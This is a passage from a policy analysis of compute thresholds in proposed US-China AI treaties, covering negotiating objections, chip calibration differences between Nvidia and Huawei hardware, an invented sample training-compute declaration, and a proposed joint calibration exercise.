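A ban at 10^24 FLOP therefore depends on finding sites with about 1,000 chips, or on tracking nearly every chip from the factory. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor compliance with its hardware threshold of 16 H100s. It notes that such a cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but this assumes 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation and 16 bits, the cluster would take five years.

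### Objections from the negotiating table

#### The Chinese government may distrust an American metric

Total processing performance (TPP) comes from the rules the United States uses to deny chips to China. Washington tightened those rules again just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that declarations in TPP would help American officials find the next chip to ban.

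Negotiators could avoid TPP by having declarations list operations in the number format actually used, along with the chip type and hours. Chinese engineers should also help write the rule from the start. But a new unit would not remove the conflict, because information about China's chips would help US export officials in any unit. The United States might have to promise not to use declarations for licensing decisions, and China would have little way to check that it did so.

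Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips a reward for countries that accept an international inspection system. This could be a strong incentive for countries that import all their chips. For China, it would work only if the United States relaxed its export controls, and it would weaken as Chinese manufacturers improved.

#### Declarations could reveal military capacity

Scher and colleagues would require each country to register the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in every covered cluster, and to update the register every 90 days. Such a register would help a military planner find targets.

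Governments could begin with training totals, which do not reveal where the chips are. They could also keep the details confidential between them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1991 START treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates of missile sites in a classified agreement. Or they could exchange only a cryptographic fingerprint of the register. A government could then open one entry during an inspection and prove that it had not changed the entry since the exchange. None of these measures would help if a government left its military laboratories out of the register, so secrecy would still seriously limit any agreement.

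#### Chinese chips need their own calibration

A definition based on one company's chip can apply very differently to other companies' chips. Scher and colleagues cover any cluster with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. They include memory to prevent developers from splitting a forbidden run across many small clusters.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory per chip, compared with the H100's 80. Eleven 910Cs would exceed the memory limit, although their combined TPP equals that of only about nine H100s. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes in its original version, so 14 H20s would also exceed the limit, with a combined TPP equal to that of about two H100s.

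The memory limit may be justified, but Chinese negotiators would notice its effect. Peak speeds are also a poor guide to how well each chip's software works in practice, which only a test on both countries' hardware could establish.

#### Revision may be slower than progress

The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure for changes can take about a year. At the pace MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a third of its original level in that time. Stopping large training runs would not solve the problem of this falling requirement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute past innovations needed and finds that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

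Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body change thresholds immediately when delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either government could therefore restore the earlier, looser limit by refusing to vote.

A treaty could reverse this default, for example by cutting the limit by a factor of three every year unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators set the rate by giving new models a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the limit when a model matches the performance of earlier models with less compute. This seems better than a fixed schedule, if governments can agree on the tests.

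Automatic reductions would eventually make the limit low enough to exceed with hidden chips. After two annual threefold cuts, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would be about 1.1 × 10^25, within reach of a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. The counting rule would need changing less often than the limit, mainly when developers adopted a new training technique.

### A sample declaration

The invented declaration below lists each activity separately, so that a government can apply its own counting rule.

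| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activities counted | Pre-training: 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP<br>Reinforcement learning, including generated attempts: 2.4 × 10^25<br>Private synthetic data: 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Activities listed separately | Training of an earlier model that generated the synthetic data: 3.0 × 10^25<br>Abandoned runs, weights discarded: 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Number format | 8-bit for pre-training and abandoned runs, 16-bit for the rest |
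| Chip type and number | 20,000 H200s at one site |
| Chip-hours | Pre-training: 28.1 million<br>Reinforcement learning: 26.9 million<br>Synthetic data: 10.1 million<br>Abandoned runs: 6.0 million<br>Idle: 5.7 million |
| Period | 160 days |
| Error | 10% either way |
| Evidence | Scheduler logs and chip serial numbers; model configuration available for inspection on site |

The five chip-hour entries add up to 76.8 million hours, the total available from 20,000 chips over 160 days. No law clearly counts the abandoned runs, but they are listed because leaving them out would create a gap of six million hours. The earlier model's hours belong in a previous declaration.

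Each regime would read the same document differently:

| Regime | Relevant figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25: notification and a presumption of systemic risk |
| California and New York | 9.4 × 10^25, or 1.03 × 10^26 if synthetic data counts | Unclear whether it exceeds 10^26 |
| South Korea | Probably the same two figures | Unclear; technology and risk criteria also apply |
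| China | No training threshold | Duties depend on whether the developer offers the model to the public |
| US remote-access rule | 317 million TPP | Training total irrelevant; far above 12 million if the site is serving a Chinese company |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | At least 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Aguirre's proposal | 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP, including the earlier model | Report required, but below the cap |

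The declaration shows exactly where the disagreement over California's synthetic data question lies, but it does not settle the question. It also shows that the 10% error matters more than that question, because either of the possible Californian totals could be above or below 10^26.

The breakdown shows that reinforcement learning took about a quarter of the compute used to train the model directly, which a competitor might want to know. The developer could give the full document to its own regulator and send only the totals abroad. A foreign government could request the breakdown when a total is close to a threshold.

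### A proposal for joint calibration

Before relying on such declarations, the United States and China could each train the same reference model on their own chips and compare the records. The following plan is a proposal that neither government has agreed to.

The model should be too small to be dangerous or commercially valuable. A dense language model with 7 billion parameters and 240 billion training tokens would take about 10^22 FLOP (6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^11). At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, this requires about 7,100 H100-hours, which would cost around $13,000 at $1.80 an hour. The exercise could proceed in five steps:

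1. Both sides publish the model design, code and data, and agree on the exact number of operations.
2. American engineers train the model on H100s and Chinese engineers train it on Ascend 910Cs. Observers from the other country watch each run.
3. Both teams record chip-hours, energy use and readings from the chips' own counters.
4. They repeat the exercise with 8-bit arithmetic, using integers where a chip lacks an 8-bit floating-point mode. They then add a reinforcement learning stage and an abandoned run.
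5. Each side gives the other the chip records from several further runs but withholds the totals. The other side estimates them, and the size of its mistakes helps to set the error margin in the annex.

If the Chinese run took 11,000 Ascend-hours, one Ascend-hour would be worth about 0.64 H100-hours for this model, although the ratio of the chips' peak speeds is 0.81. The difference would mean that the Ascend chips achieved about 32% utilisation, compared with 40% for the H100s. If American officials counted Ascend chips at the 0.81 ratio, Chinese officials could cite the measured ratio to object.

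A government might run its chips inefficiently so that its later declarations converted into fewer operations. To make this harder, engineers from the other country could try to improve the code, and the annex could use the best result either team achieved. The published peak speed would still be an upper bound.

A small run also cannot show how well 100,000 chips work together, so the two governments could follow it with a larger test. They could repeat the exercise whenever either country introduced an important new chip. Even a successful test would calibrate only the chips that both sides had agreed to measure.
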